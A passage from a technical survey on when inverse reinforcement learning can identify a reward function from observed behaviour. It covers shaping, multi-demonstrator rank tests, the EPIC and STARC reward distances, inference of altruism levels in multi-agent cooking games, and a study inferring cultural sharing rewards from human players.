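Skalse and Abate credit the idea to a 1999 paper by Ng and colleagues, who proved that shaping preserves the best policies under any dynamics, as long as the discount factor stays the same. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) note that adding a constant to every reward is a case of shaping. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9, a potential of −10 on every state adds 1 to each reward. They also note that any added term that isn't shaping will, for some reward and some dynamics, replace the best policies with entirely different ones.

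The same method applies to the cook's reward. Adding a potential of −2 to the state in which the partner has an onion lowers the reward for a useful gift from 3 to 1.2 and raises the reward for keeping an onion when the partner already has one from 2 to 4. An unneeded gift now earns 0.2, and keeping an onion when the partner has none still earns 2. The immediate reward is now higher for keeping an onion than for giving it to a partner who has none, but the cook still alternates between giving and keeping, with the same return of about 25.3. The earlier conclusion that a useful gift must earn more than 2 therefore holds only if the other three rewards in the table stay the same.

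### Reward moved between possible outcomes

When the partner stands across the room and half of the throws end on the floor, the cook has to choose before knowing where the onion will land. Only the average reward for throwing can affect that choice. A cook who gets a reward of 3 when the onion arrives and 0 when it falls averages 1.5. So does a cook who gets 1.5 either way, and so does one who gets 0 when the onion arrives and 3 when it falls. The observer can't tell these three cooks apart, even though the third prefers the onion to land on the floor.

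Skalse and Abate call this change *S′-redistribution*, after the symbol for the next state. Two rewards differ by S′-redistribution if, for every state and action, they have the same average over the next states:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R_1(s,a,s')\big] = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R_2(s,a,s')\big].$$

An outcome that never happens has no weight in this average, so its reward can be any number. In the original kitchen, the cook hands over every onion safely, so a record from that kitchen is consistent with any reward for an onion landing on the floor.

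### What each behavioural model leaves open

Counting unknowns shows how large the ambiguity must be. Cao and colleagues consider rewards that depend only on the state and the action, which leaves S′-redistribution aside. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, such a reward has $nk$ numbers, but the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent ones because the action probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves $n$ numbers undetermined, one per state. In the original kitchen, four rewards must be inferred from two rates of giving.

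For a demonstrator who follows maximum causal entropy, Cao and colleagues also work out what the free numbers are. Choose any value $v(s)$ for each state. There is then exactly one reward that produces the observed policy and gives the states those values:

$$R(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[v(s')\big].$$

Setting $v = 0$ everywhere is permissible and makes the reward for each action proportional to the logarithm of its probability. The cook gives to an empty-handed partner 57 per cent of the time, so this choice of $v$ makes the reward for giving about 0.3 higher than the reward for keeping, whereas the true difference is 1. The cook gives less often than a difference of 1 would suggest because a gift now makes the next onion less useful. But the same choices also fit a cook who considers only the current onion and slightly prefers to give. Each choice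 depends on the sum of the immediate reward and the value of what follows, so the record of choices cannot determine how much each contributes.

Skalse and Abate prove exactly which changes each of the three standard models fails to detect.

| Behavioural model | Changes that leave the record the same | What all the candidate rewards agree on |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann choice | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution | The ranking of all policies |
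| Maximum causal entropy | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution | The ranking of all policies |
| Optimal choice | Any change that keeps the same actions best in every state | The best policies |

The last column assumes that the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same. Under that assumption, the ambiguity of the two noisy models is harmless. Skalse and Abate show that two rewards rank all policies identically if and only if they differ by shaping, redistribution and a positive change of scale. Rewards that produce the same behaviour under Boltzmann choice or maximum causal entropy differ only in these ways. A machine that works in the cook's kitchen with the cook's discount factor can therefore use any of the candidate rewards without loss, provided that the cook chooses as the model assumes. The guarantee doesn't extend to a kitchen with different dynamics or a machine with a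 different discount factor.

Far more reward functions fit the same behaviour if the observer assumes that choices are optimal. The observer can pick any new value $\psi(s)$ for each state, then choose rewards so that $\mathbb{E}[R + \gamma\psi(s')]$ equals $\psi(s)$ for each best action and is lower, by any amount, for every other action. If the walker in the corridor always advances, the reward for lingering in the middle could be 0 or −1,000.

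All of these rewards rank the same behaviour best, but they can rank everything else differently. Gleave and colleagues describe a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent goes to A, as the user would want, and the mistake stays hidden for as long as A is available. According to Skalse and Abate, the best policy always reveals the whole ranking only in settings with one state and two actions, like the simpler kitchen.

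Rewards that explain the same behaviour are guaranteed to agree on which policies are best only if we also assume that a demonstrator with several equally good actions takes each of them at least sometimes. Without this assumption, an action that never appears in the record might be just as good as those that do. A constant reward, which makes all actions equally good, would then fit the record too, and the observer can no longer be sure which policies are best.

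### Watching under more than one condition

Shaping cancels out only at the discount factor in its formula. Suppose a second, less patient person walks the same corridor with a discount factor of 0.5. Under the shaped reward, they would stay in the middle, because advancing would lose them 9 while staying forever would lose them only 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ⋯ = 2. Under the original reward, they would walk on to the goal. Someone who sees them reach the goal, and knows that both walkers share a reward, can therefore rule out the shaped version.

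Cao and colleagues prove that two demonstrators' policies together usually fix the reward up to a constant if both demonstrators follow maximum causal entropy policies and share a reward, but have different discount factors or face different dynamics. This holds when no change to the reward, other than adding a constant, would leave both policies the same. If the demonstrators don't share a reward, the equations for recovering it may have no solution, so the method partly checks the assumption that they do.

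Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this condition into one that a computer can check. Each policy yields a formula for the reward that contains an unknown value for every state. Setting the two formulas equal produces linear equations in $2|\mathcal S|$ unknowns, where $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states. Since no record can ever reveal an added constant, the best possible outcome is that the equations settle everything else. This happens if and only if

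$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix} = 2|\mathcal S|-1,$$

where $T^i_a$ is the table of probabilities of moving between states when demonstrator $i$ takes action $a$, and the rank counts how many of the equations are independent. If only the discount factors differ, the test becomes simpler: the differences between the actions' tables, stacked on top of one another, must have rank $|\mathcal S|-1$. In the corridor, there is one difference to compute:

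$$T_{\text{advance}} - T_{\text{stay}} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 & 0\\ 0 & -1 & 1\\ 0 & 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The rows stand for start, middle and goal. The first two are independent, so the rank is 2, one less than the number of states. Two walkers with different discount factors are therefore enough to identify the corridor reward up to a constant.

It may be easier to change a person's surroundings than to find two people who differ only in patience. Suppose the cook spends a second week in a kitchen where, half the time the cook keeps an onion, a waiter brings the partner one. The cook faces the same choice, but keeping the onion now has different consequences for the partner. The matrix for the two weeks has rank 3, one less than twice the number of states, so the two sets of choices identify all four rewards up to a constant.

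This conclusion requires each action in each state to have the same reward in both weeks. That fails if the cook is pleased whenever the partner gets an onion, including from the waiter, because keeping an onion is then worth more in the second week than in the first. It also fails if the cook throws onions across the room, because the average reward for giving then depends on how many throws land.

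Passing the rank test also does not guarantee an accurate answer. In the corridor, discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89 pass the test, and so do 0.90 and 0.50. Suppose the entropy weight is 1 and the only error is in one walker's estimated log-probability of staying at the start. The resulting error in the inferred value of the start, relative to the goal, is 100 times as large as the original error for the first pair and 2.5 times as large for the second. Cao and colleagues warn about this sensitivity in general terms. Rolland and colleagues add that errors in the estimated dynamics can make the test itself misleading, and they derive a margin by which the estimated matrix must pass.

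In their simulations, the test worked as the theory predicts. They generated 100 random problems with 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank was always 35, the required 2 × 18 − 1. They also recovered the reward, up to a constant, on a grid of 100 squares, where one expert's moves went to a random neighbouring square 40 per cent of the time and the other's 20 per cent. The experts were simulated agents that followed the assumed behavioural model exactly, so the results confirm the mathematics but don't show that people would provide such clean evidence.

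Designing the environments lets an observer narrow down the reward further. Amin and Singh studied optimal demonstrators whose rewards depend only on the state. They found that an observer who can choose any dynamics needs only a few well-chosen environments to remove all of the experimental ambiguity. The reward's unit and zero point remain undetermined, because optimal demonstrators, unlike noisy ones, reveal nothing about scale.

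Deadlines provide another kind of variation. When the cook picks up the last onion of the night, no later choice depends on it, so the decision reflects only the immediate reward and the value of the final state. Earlier choices then show how much the cook weighs future rewards. Cao and colleagues prove that choices made under a fixed deadline can identify the reward up to a constant if the reward doesn't change over time and the observer knows the value of each final state. For the corridor, a horizon of three steps is enough.

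### What no number of demonstrators can reveal

Some parts of a reward never affect anyone's choices. Rolland and colleagues prove that identification fails, however many demonstrators there are, if the state includes an *exogenous variable*, one that changes independently of the demonstrator's actions and the rest of the state. Weather and stock market movements are typical examples. A cook might love busy nights, but if the cook can't influence how many diners arrive, a bonus for busy nights adds the same amount to the value of every policy. An observer could still learn from the cook's choices whether the cook is more generous on busy nights, but not whether the cook enjoys them.

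Rolland and colleagues illustrate the result with a grid of 400 states in which a random wind pushes the agent. Adding experts who had faced different winds narrowed the set of candidate rewards until there were four experts, and adding more did not narrow it further. In a standard economic model of a firm's investment, where productivity varies on its own, the rank was 552, well short of the required 799.

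### Narrowing the reward in advance

In the investment example, the observer can remove the ambiguity by assuming that the firm's reward is a weighted sum of three known features (its sales, the capital it has left after depreciation, and its new investment). Rolland and colleagues show that the two experts' policies then determine the reward exactly, including any additive constant, because no weighted sum of the three features is the same in every state.

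Another common restriction is to let the reward depend only on the state, as in the version of adversarial IRL that recovered the true reward in small random problems. Cao and colleagues found that the original account of when this works was imprecise, and gave an exact condition. In deterministic environments, two states are linked if different actions can lead to them from the same state. A single demonstrator then identifies a state-only reward, up to a constant, if and only if a chain of links joins all of the states. The corridor meets this condition because the walker can stay at the start or move to the middle, and can stay in the middle or move to the goal.

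The state-only reward that fits the corridor is 0 at the start, 0 in the middle and 1/9 for every step spent at the goal. From the middle, moving to the goal and staying there is worth 0.9 × (1/9)/(1 − 0.9) = 1, the same as the original reward for arriving. Restricting the reward to states makes the answer unique, but the true reward in this example was for reaching the goal, with nothing for being there, so the restriction rules it out and leaves an equivalent one. Such a restriction therefore needs support from outside the record, such as an independent reason to think that the person cares about where they are and not about how they got there.

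Recorded choices can sometimes contradict a restriction on the reward function, such as the assumption that reward depends only on the state. With several actions in each state, a state-only reward has to satisfy more equations than it has unknowns, so there may be no such reward that explains the observed policy. When one does exist, as in the corridor example, the fit can't show that the restriction is false.

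### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Subtracting one reward from another is a poor way to compare them, because very different numbers can describe the same preferences. The two corridor rewards differ by 9 on one move and by 10 on another, yet they are equivalent. Numerically close rewards can also produce opposite behaviour. A person whose reward for reaching the goal is 0.01 walks to it, while a person whose reward is −0.01 avoids it.

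A useful distance between reward functions must be zero when they differ only in ways that don't change behaviour. A metric can't do this, because it allows a distance of zero only between identical objects. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that researchers instead use a *pseudometric*, which also allows a distance of zero between different objects.

Gleave and colleagues built the first such measure, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It starts by removing any potential shaping:

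$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random from distributions the user chooses. The formula subtracts the average reward for leaving the current state and adds the discounted average for leaving the next one. If shaping has changed a state's potential, these averages shift by enough to cancel the change, and the last term cancels any remaining constant.

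To apply the formula to the corridor, suppose that every state is equally likely to follow every other, and that any move into the goal from elsewhere earns 1 under the original reward. The move from middle to goal is worth 1 under the original reward and −9 under the shaped one, and the formula adjusts both values to 0.47. The move from start to middle is worth 0 and 9, and both values become −0.23. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen range of moves and converts it into a distance, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. Correlation does not depend on units, so the distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exactly opposed ones.

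Gleave and colleagues also proved an upper limit on *regret*, the true reward lost by following the best policy for the wrong reward. The limit is proportional to the EPIC distance and applies even to dynamics nobody has yet observed, as long as the chosen range of moves covers those the best policies make. The limit can be very loose. In the corridor, with every move equally likely, it is no lower than the largest possible regret until the distance drops below about a thousandth.

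EPIC doesn't depend on the dynamics, which helps when the next environment is unknown. But it therefore also evaluates rewards on moves that can't happen, such as a jump from the start of the corridor straight to the goal. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that a learned reward may be inaccurate on moves that were not in its training data. It proposes a measure that takes the dynamics into account but gives no limit on regret.

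Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, also use the dynamics, and they remove S′-redistribution as well as shaping. One way to do this is to choose any policy $\pi$, compute the expected return $V^\pi(s)$ from each state, and replace the reward with

$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R(s,a,s') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(s')\big].$$

If $\pi$ is the policy of always advancing along the corridor, both the original and the shaped reward become the same list: 0 for advancing, −0.09 for staying at the start, −0.1 for staying in the middle and 0 at the goal. This list is easier to interpret than either set of rewards, because the negative numbers are the return the walker loses by pausing for one step. The remaining steps divide each list by its overall size to remove the unit, then measure the distance between the results.

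A STARC distance of zero means that two rewards rank all policies identically in the given environment. All the rewards that fit a record of Boltzmann choices are therefore at distance zero from one another, but those that fit a record of optimal choices generally are not. Skalse and colleagues prove that the distance gives both upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret. A small distance guarantees low regret, and a large one guarantees that some change of policy would look like an improvement under one reward but do real damage under the other. EPIC provides neither guarantee under their broader definition of regret, which covers every pair of policies, not only the optimal ones. In their experiments, STARC distances also tracked worst-case regret more closely than the two earlier measures did.

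A STARC distance applies to only one set of dynamics and one discount factor. Two rewards at distance zero in the old kitchen may be far apart in a new one, so the observer has to know where the machine will work before computing the distance.

All of these measures compare two rewards, and with human demonstrators an observer can only compare inferred rewards with each other. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping the results of different methods and data sets, arguing that a reward many methods arrive at is more likely to be right. This is reasonable if the methods make different assumptions, but methods that share a behavioural model can agree closely and all be wrong in the same way.

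## Separating the components of a reward

Someone who asks whether the cook cares about the partner is asking about one part of the reward. A *component* is a feature multiplied by its weight. In the simpler kitchen, where the partner is always empty-handed, giving an onion away costs the cook something and benefits the partner, so the reward has two components:

$$R(\text{give}) = w_{\text{partner}} \times \text{partner's benefit} - w_{\text{own}} \times \text{cook's cost}, \qquad R(\text{keep}) = 0.$$

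Reward functions that rank all policies identically are interchangeable for a machine that stays in the cook's kitchen. But they can still have completely different values of $w_{\text{partner}}$, the number needed to answer the question.

The size of a weight depends on the unit of its feature. An observer who measures the partner's benefit in half-onions instead of onions gets half the weight, although the cook's preferences haven't changed. Comparing two weights therefore makes sense only if their features share a unit. In the investment example from Rolland and colleagues, the true weights are 1 on sales, 1 on the capital the firm has left and −1 on new investment. These weights are easy to interpret because all three features are amounts of money.

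### How a weight can be undetermined

If a feature is the same for every available option, the observed choices are consistent with any weight on it. If the storeroom sends the partner a carrot whatever the cook does, the carrot adds the same amount to the reward for giving and the reward for keeping, so it cancels out of the log-odds. A fixed bonus for every onion the cook handles also cancels, but only if the cook can't change the number of onions. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel behaviour, notes that adding a constant to a reward is harmless only when the length of the run is controlled. If the cook could go home early, the decision to stay would provide some evidence about the bonus.

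When two features always vary together, their weights can't be inferred separately from choices. If every gift lowers the cook's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 1, we can infer only the difference $w_{\text{partner}} - w_{\text{own}}$. A cook with weights of 0 on the partner's payoff and 1.39 on their own shares 20 onions in 100, and so does a cook with weights of 10 and 11.39. Yet the first is entirely selfish, while the second cares almost as much about the partner as about themselves.

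Potential shaping can also make a component's weight impossible to identify. Suppose the cook puts onions for the partner on a counter that starts the shift empty and is cleared by a cleaner at the end. The cook feels a pleasure of $w$ whenever an onion lands on the counter and a displeasure of $w$ whenever one leaves it. Without discounting, these feelings cancel over the shift whatever the cook does, so $w$ could be 0 or 1,000. No record from this kitchen can therefore determine the weight of "onions arriving on the partner's counter, minus onions leaving it", even though it looks like a natural measure of helpfulness.

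A single test covers all three cases. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, when the demonstrator follows maximum causal entropy, a change of weights leaves behaviour the same exactly when the resulting change in reward is potential shaping, apart from changes in situations the demonstrator never reaches. To find such changes, the observer computes how much more of each feature an action brings, now and later, than the policy brings on average. The observer then multiplies these differences in pairs and averages the products over the policy's choices. The resulting matrix is the curvature of the fit, up to a constant factor, and any combination of weights that it maps to zero is undetermined. These combinations don't depend on the true weights, so the observer can run the test for a demonstrator who acts at random, before recording any choices.

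### Two kitchens, two equations

In kitchen A, the cook loses 1 by giving a gift. In kitchen B, where onions are more plentiful, the cook loses 0.5. The partner gains 1 in both kitchens, and the rationality parameter is 1.

| Kitchen | Cook's cost | Partner's benefit | Onions shared | What the log-odds imply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 20% | $w_{\text{partner}} - w_{\text{own}} = -1.39$ |
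| B | 0.5 | 1 | 50% | $w_{\text{partner}} - 0.5\,w_{\text{own}} = 0$ |

Either kitchen alone gives one equation in two unknowns. Together they give $w_{\text{own}} \approx 2.77$ and $w_{\text{partner}} \approx 1.39$.

The curvature test predicts this. For a cook who gives at random half of the time, and with the partner's benefit listed before the cook's cost, the matrices are

$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0.25\\ 0.25 & 0.25\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{kitchen A}} + \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0.125\\ 0.125 & 0.0625\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{kitchen B}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.375\\ 0.375 & 0.3125\end{pmatrix}.$$

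Each matrix on the left has a determinant of zero, so choices in that kitchen alone cannot identify some combination of the weights. Because that combination differs between kitchens, the sum of the matrices has a positive determinant, and choices from the kitchens together identify all the weights.

However, the determinant is only about 0.016, so the estimates are imprecise. With 100 choices in each kitchen, the standard error is about 0.47 for the weight on the partner's benefit, compared with 0.25 for the difference that can be estimated from kitchen A alone. If gifts in kitchen B cost 0.9 instead of 0.5, the standard error for the weight would rise to about 3.2, more than twice the weight.

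An observer who can choose the kitchens should therefore choose those that would reveal most about the poorly determined parts of the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) uses the same curvature to pick environments this way. In simulated mazes, a version of the method was as accurate after 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes was after 100. It often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The simulated expert wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that it was indifferent between the squares it could reach. Kitchen B is useful for a similar reason, because a cook who shares half of the onions is indifferent at that price.

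### Why only the ratio survives

If the rationality parameter is 2 instead of 1, the weights become 1.39 and 0.69. Both pairs of weights fit the record equally well, and in both, a benefit to the partner counts half as much as an equal cost to the cook. This ratio can be interpreted without knowing the rationality parameter, but a claim such as "the cook's concern for the partner is 1.39" is meaningful only once that parameter is fixed.

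Even the ratio requires the cook to be equally reliable in both kitchens, unless one of the records shows indifference. Suppose the cook had shared 40 per cent of the onions in kitchen B. With a rationality parameter of 1 in both kitchens, the weights are 1.96 on the cook's own cost and 0.58 on the partner's benefit. If kitchen B is so hectic that the parameter there is only 0.5, the same record gives weights of 1.15 and −0.24, which implies that the cook is mildly spiteful towards the partner rather than slightly caring.

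The calculated weight on the partner's benefit also includes the weight on everything that accompanies it. If the partner says thank you for each onion in both kitchens, 1.39 is the combined weight on the benefit and the thanks. As before, the two features vary together, but here the observer never listed one of them.

### Neural networks have no weights to read off

Changing a neural network's inputs shows how its reward responds to the partner's situation, but the result depends on which of many equivalent rewards the network learned. One network might reproduce the cook's choices using the original rewards, under which a useful gift scores higher than keeping the onion. Another might reproduce them using the shaped rewards from the previous section, under which the gift scores lower. Before changing the inputs, the observer has to remove the shaping, either by standardising the reward,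 as EPIC and STARC do, or by collecting records from several environments.

Learned features raise a further difficulty, because the same reward can be described using different sets of features. The two-kitchen cook's reward has weights of 2.77 on their own gains and 1.39 on the partner's. It can also be written with weights of 2.08 on the pair's total gain and 0.69 on the cook's lead over the partner. The first description suggests a person who cares half as much about the partner as about themselves, and the second suggests a team player who likes to be ahead. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which learns features and weights together, had to re-express the recovered weights in a chosen set of features and standardise them before comparing them with the true ones. Villin and colleagues suggest a network whose last layer is a weighted sum,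 so that the curvature test applies to that layer, though somebody would still have to work out what the features in it represent.

### When the partner's reward is unknown too

In the two kitchens, the observer knew how much an onion benefited the partner. More often the observer has to infer this as well, from what the partner does. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, work out when that is possible. In their model, agent $i$ in a group $g$ of $n$ agents pursues the reward

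$$R_i^{g} = r_i(s,a_i) + \lambda_i \times \underbrace{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k\neq i} r_k(s,a_k)}_{\text{average reward of the others in } g}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the agent's own reward, which the paper calls intrinsic, and $\lambda_i$ is its *altruism level*. An agent with a level of 0 is selfish, one with a level of 1 values the others' average reward as much as its own, and one with a negative level would give up some of its own reward to make the others worse off. With two people, the formula is the agent's own reward plus $\lambda$ times the partner's. If the partner's own reward for an onion is the benefit of 1 in the table, the cook from the two kitchens would have an altruism level of 1.39/2.77, or 0.5.

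Each agent's best behaviour now depends on what the others do, so the behavioural model needs an equilibrium. Villin and Dimitrakakis use the *quantal response equilibrium*, in which every agent follows its maximum causal entropy policy given the others' policies.

An earlier version of the paper, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), contains the proofs, which show why records from one group are not enough. At equilibrium, each agent's choices satisfy

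$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi_i(a \mid s) = r_i(s,a) + \frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k\neq i} \bar r_k(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_i(s')\big] - V_i(s),$$

where $\bar r_k(s)$ is the average reward that agent $k$ earns in state $s$, and $V_i$ is agent $i$'s expected return, including the bonus for unpredictability. Everyone moves at the same moment, so agent $i$'s action can't affect what the others earn in that step. The altruism term therefore depends only on the state, and the observer can move any part of it into $r_i$ without changing the predicted choices.

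For example, suppose the partner earns 2 on average whenever the pot is full. A cook with an altruism level of 0.5 then gains 1 from a full pot, and behaves the same way as a selfish cook who values full pots themselves at 1. If we instead pair each cook with a partner who earns nothing from a full pot, only the selfish cook keeps filling it.

Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that this remedy works in general. Suppose each of $n+1$ agents is observed at equilibrium in two different groups. The records then determine every agent's altruism level exactly, and its own reward up to a constant, if and only if each agent's two groups satisfy the rank condition from the previous section. That condition applies to the dynamics the agent faces after averaging over the others' behaviour, so the others must behave differently enough between the two groups. Three groups can be enough, as when three chefs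 work in each of the three possible pairs.

The observer can't avoid the conclusion by raising the cook's altruism level and shrinking the partner's reward to match, because the partner's own choices fix the size of that reward. However, the proof also requires the others' average rewards to vary from state to state, and to vary differently in the two groups. The proof treats this as a consequence of the rank condition, but it doesn't follow from that condition. If nobody else in the kitchen wanted anything for themselves, the cook's altruism level would be multiplied by zero, and no choice could reveal it, however differently the others behaved.

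### Results with simulated agents

The theorem assumes that the observer knows the policies and the rationality parameter. For finite records, Villin and Dimitrakakis use a Bayesian method. It first finds the policies that could plausibly have produced the record, then gives more weight to rewards under which each agent's policy is close to a noisy best response to the others'. They place a separate prior on the rationality parameter.

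The method was tested on randomly generated games with three players, 512 states and five actions, with the players drawn from a pool of four agents. The observer had 200 runs of 1,000 steps, either all from one group of three or divided among the four possible groups. On a scale where random guessing scores 1, the error in the estimated altruism levels was 0.35 with one group and 0.02 with four. The error in the estimates of the agents' own rewards was about seven times as large with one group as with four.

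However, another of their methods, which computes the full equilibrium for every candidate reward, had an altruism error of only 0.06 with one group, against 0.04 with four. The theorem concerns what choices alone determine, and the prior may have supplied some of the remaining information. The prior clearly mattered in the appendices to the earlier version, where both methods did no better than random guessing at the players' own rewards when the prior was almost flat, even though they had used several groups in the main tests. The equilibrium method also performed less well with four players.

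A second experiment used a small kitchen with 3,420 states, modelled on the cooking video game Overcooked. Three simulated chefs worked in pairs. One earned a reward for delivering soup, one for cooking it and one for both. Their altruism levels lay between −0.25 and 0, so all were selfish or slightly spiteful. The observer had 1,000 runs, either all from one pair or split across the three pairs.

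Villin and Dimitrakakis then replaced one chef with an AI partner that maximised the inferred rewards at an altruism level they set between −8 and 8. The remaining chef pursued their true own reward. The last column of the table shows how far that chef's return was from what it would have been with an AI that knew the true rewards. Lower values are better throughout the table.

| Method | Pairs observed | Altruism error | Own-reward error | Error in chef's return |
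|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step Bayesian method | Three | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| Two-step Bayesian method | One | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.330 |
| Multi-agent marginal Q-learning | One | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.450 |

With three pairs, the AI could act as kindly as Villin and Dimitrakakis wanted, although it had learned only from chefs who acted less kindly. With one pair, the same method's error in the chef's return was 13 times as large as with three.

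The rival method in the last row, an existing algorithm adapted to the altruism model, failed in a more troubling way. As Villin and Dimitrakakis made the AI more altruistic, the chef it worked with gained nothing and sometimes did worse. This could happen if the AI mistakes spite for personal taste. Suppose a chef often stands in front of the pot to annoy a colleague. An AI that concludes the chef likes standing there will make room at the pot, which doesn't help if the chef really wants to deliver soup. The rival method used a different algorithm and also had only one pair, so the comparison can't show how much of the failure came from the lack of other pairs. The two rows for the Bayesian method isolate that effect, and the one-pair version shows a large loss of accuracy but no reported reversal.

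### Whether people fit the model

All of these agents were simulated to follow the assumed reward formula and play the assumed equilibrium. The experiments therefore show that the method can separate altruism from own reward when its assumptions hold, but each assumption may not hold for people.

The agents in a group all share one rationality parameter, which determines how the observer compares one person's rewards with another's. If the partner's true parameter is twice the cook's, the observer will infer rewards for the partner that are twice too large, and a cook with an altruism level of 0.5 will appear to have one of 0.25. Villin and Dimitrakakis describe their two-step method as free of behavioural assumptions, but it scores rewards by their distance from a Boltzmann-style response. They acknowledge that it is unclear whether such a score captures human irrationality.

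An agent's altruism level is also the same whoever it works with. The strategy of changing partners depends on this. If a cook likes one partner and resents another, each new pairing adds an unknown as well as evidence. The paper motivates its kitchen example with "interpersonal tensions", which sound like this kind of partner-specific feeling.

A single number can't describe every form of social concern. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained simulated agents in a game where apples grow only if somebody does the unrewarded work of cleaning a river. In the most productive group of purely benevolent agents, the two poorest did 96 per cent of the cleaning. Agents that instead disliked inequality each did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples. An agent that dislikes inequality helps others when it is ahead and has a reason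 to punish them when it is behind. An observer who fits one altruism level to this agent would get an average of its attitudes in these two situations, and that average would change with the other agents around it.

Finally, the agents know one another's rewards. Villin and Dimitrakakis consider this reasonable for people who are familiar with each other, and they need it because behaviour would otherwise change as the agents learned. But cooperation doesn't require such knowledge. Mohamed and colleagues let the purely benevolent agents see each other's true rewards, but the agents that disliked inequality never saw them and instead judged the others' situations by what they themselves would have earned in their place. Agents that judged this way still cooperated when two of the five valued an apple at 2 and the rest at 1. Suppose an agent that values an apple at 1 cares about one that values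 it at 2 as much as about itself. It treats the other's apple as worth 1, so an observer who knows that the apple is worth 2 to the other agent will infer an altruism level of 0.5 instead of 1, mistaking the agent's false belief for a lack of concern.

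## An experiment on altruism in a cooking game

Villin and Dimitrakakis tested their method on simulated chefs whose altruism levels they already knew. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) used a similar cooking game to infer rewards from real people's play. They asked whether an artificial agent could learn how altruistic a cultural group is by watching its members play, and then apply what it learned to new situations.

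### The game and its players

Oliveira and colleagues recruited 300 adults in the United States online, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Earlier research had described Latinos in the United States as more collectivistic on average, so the researchers expected the Latino participants to share more.

The game was a simplified version of Overcooked. Two chefs work in separate halves of a kitchen, each with their own stove and score. A soup takes three onions, and each soup delivered earns its chef 10 points. The chef on the left has a short walk to the onions, while the chef on the right has a long one. The chef on the left can help by leaving an onion on a "cooperation bridge" between the two halves, but this leaves less time to make their own soup.

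Each participant played three 60-second rounds, on the left in Rounds 1 and 3 and on the right in Round 2. The other chef was always a bot, though participants did not know this. Whenever the bot on the right passed the bridge empty-handed, it called for help, and an exclamation mark appeared on the bridge. In Round 2, a random half of the participants played with a bot that left onions for them, and the rest played with a bot that never shared.

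In Round 1, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered, compared with 0.14 for White participants. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance (P < 0.001), but the two groups overlapped a great deal. The standard deviations, 0.28 and 0.21, were larger than the averages, and nobody can share fewer than zero onions, which suggests that many people shared little or nothing while a few shared much more. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that gender, age, race and political orientation together explained only 8 per cent of the variation in sharing.

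Participants who received help in Round 2 shared about twice as much in Round 3 as they had in Round 1, while those who received no help barely changed how much they shared. Participants were randomly assigned to the helpful bot, so this is good evidence that being helped makes people share more. Ethnicity was not randomly assigned, so the difference between Latino and White participants may be due to other differences between the groups. It was also statistically significant only in Round 1.

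### From onions to rewards

Oliveira and colleagues inferred the rewards from Round 1 alone. They cut each participant's game into short *traces*, which began when the participant picked up an onion and ended when they put it on the bridge or in their own pot. They reasoned that this stretch of play best represented the difference between the groups. They also deleted the steps in which the participant stood still. Of the resulting 2,958 traces, 476 (16 per cent) ended at the bridge.

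That percentage is surprisingly high. At three onions per soup, people who share 0.14 to 0.24 onions per soup give away only about 4 to 7 per cent of their onions. The discrepancy may be because some people shared onions but delivered no soup. They would have no ratio of onions to soups, and so may have been left out of the averages.

The algorithm was the deep maximum-entropy method of Wulfmeier and colleagues. A small neural network took 18 numbers describing the current state and returned a reward. Six of the numbers gave the chef's position relative to the onion store, the bridge and the stove, four gave the direction the chef was facing, and four marked progress along the shortest path to the stove with an onion in hand. The other four recorded whether there was an onion on the bridge, whether there were onions in the pot, whether the chef was holding an onion, and whether the other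 chef was holding one. The researchers chose these features by judgement and adjusted them based on training results.

They trained one network on the Latino group's traces and another on the White group's. For reference, they trained two more on extreme behaviour, one in which the chef shares every onion and one in which the chef shares none. They compared the four rewards using a *sharing ratio*:

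$$\text{sharing ratio} = \frac{\text{average reward per step when taking an onion to the bridge}}{\text{average reward per step when taking an onion to the pot}},$$

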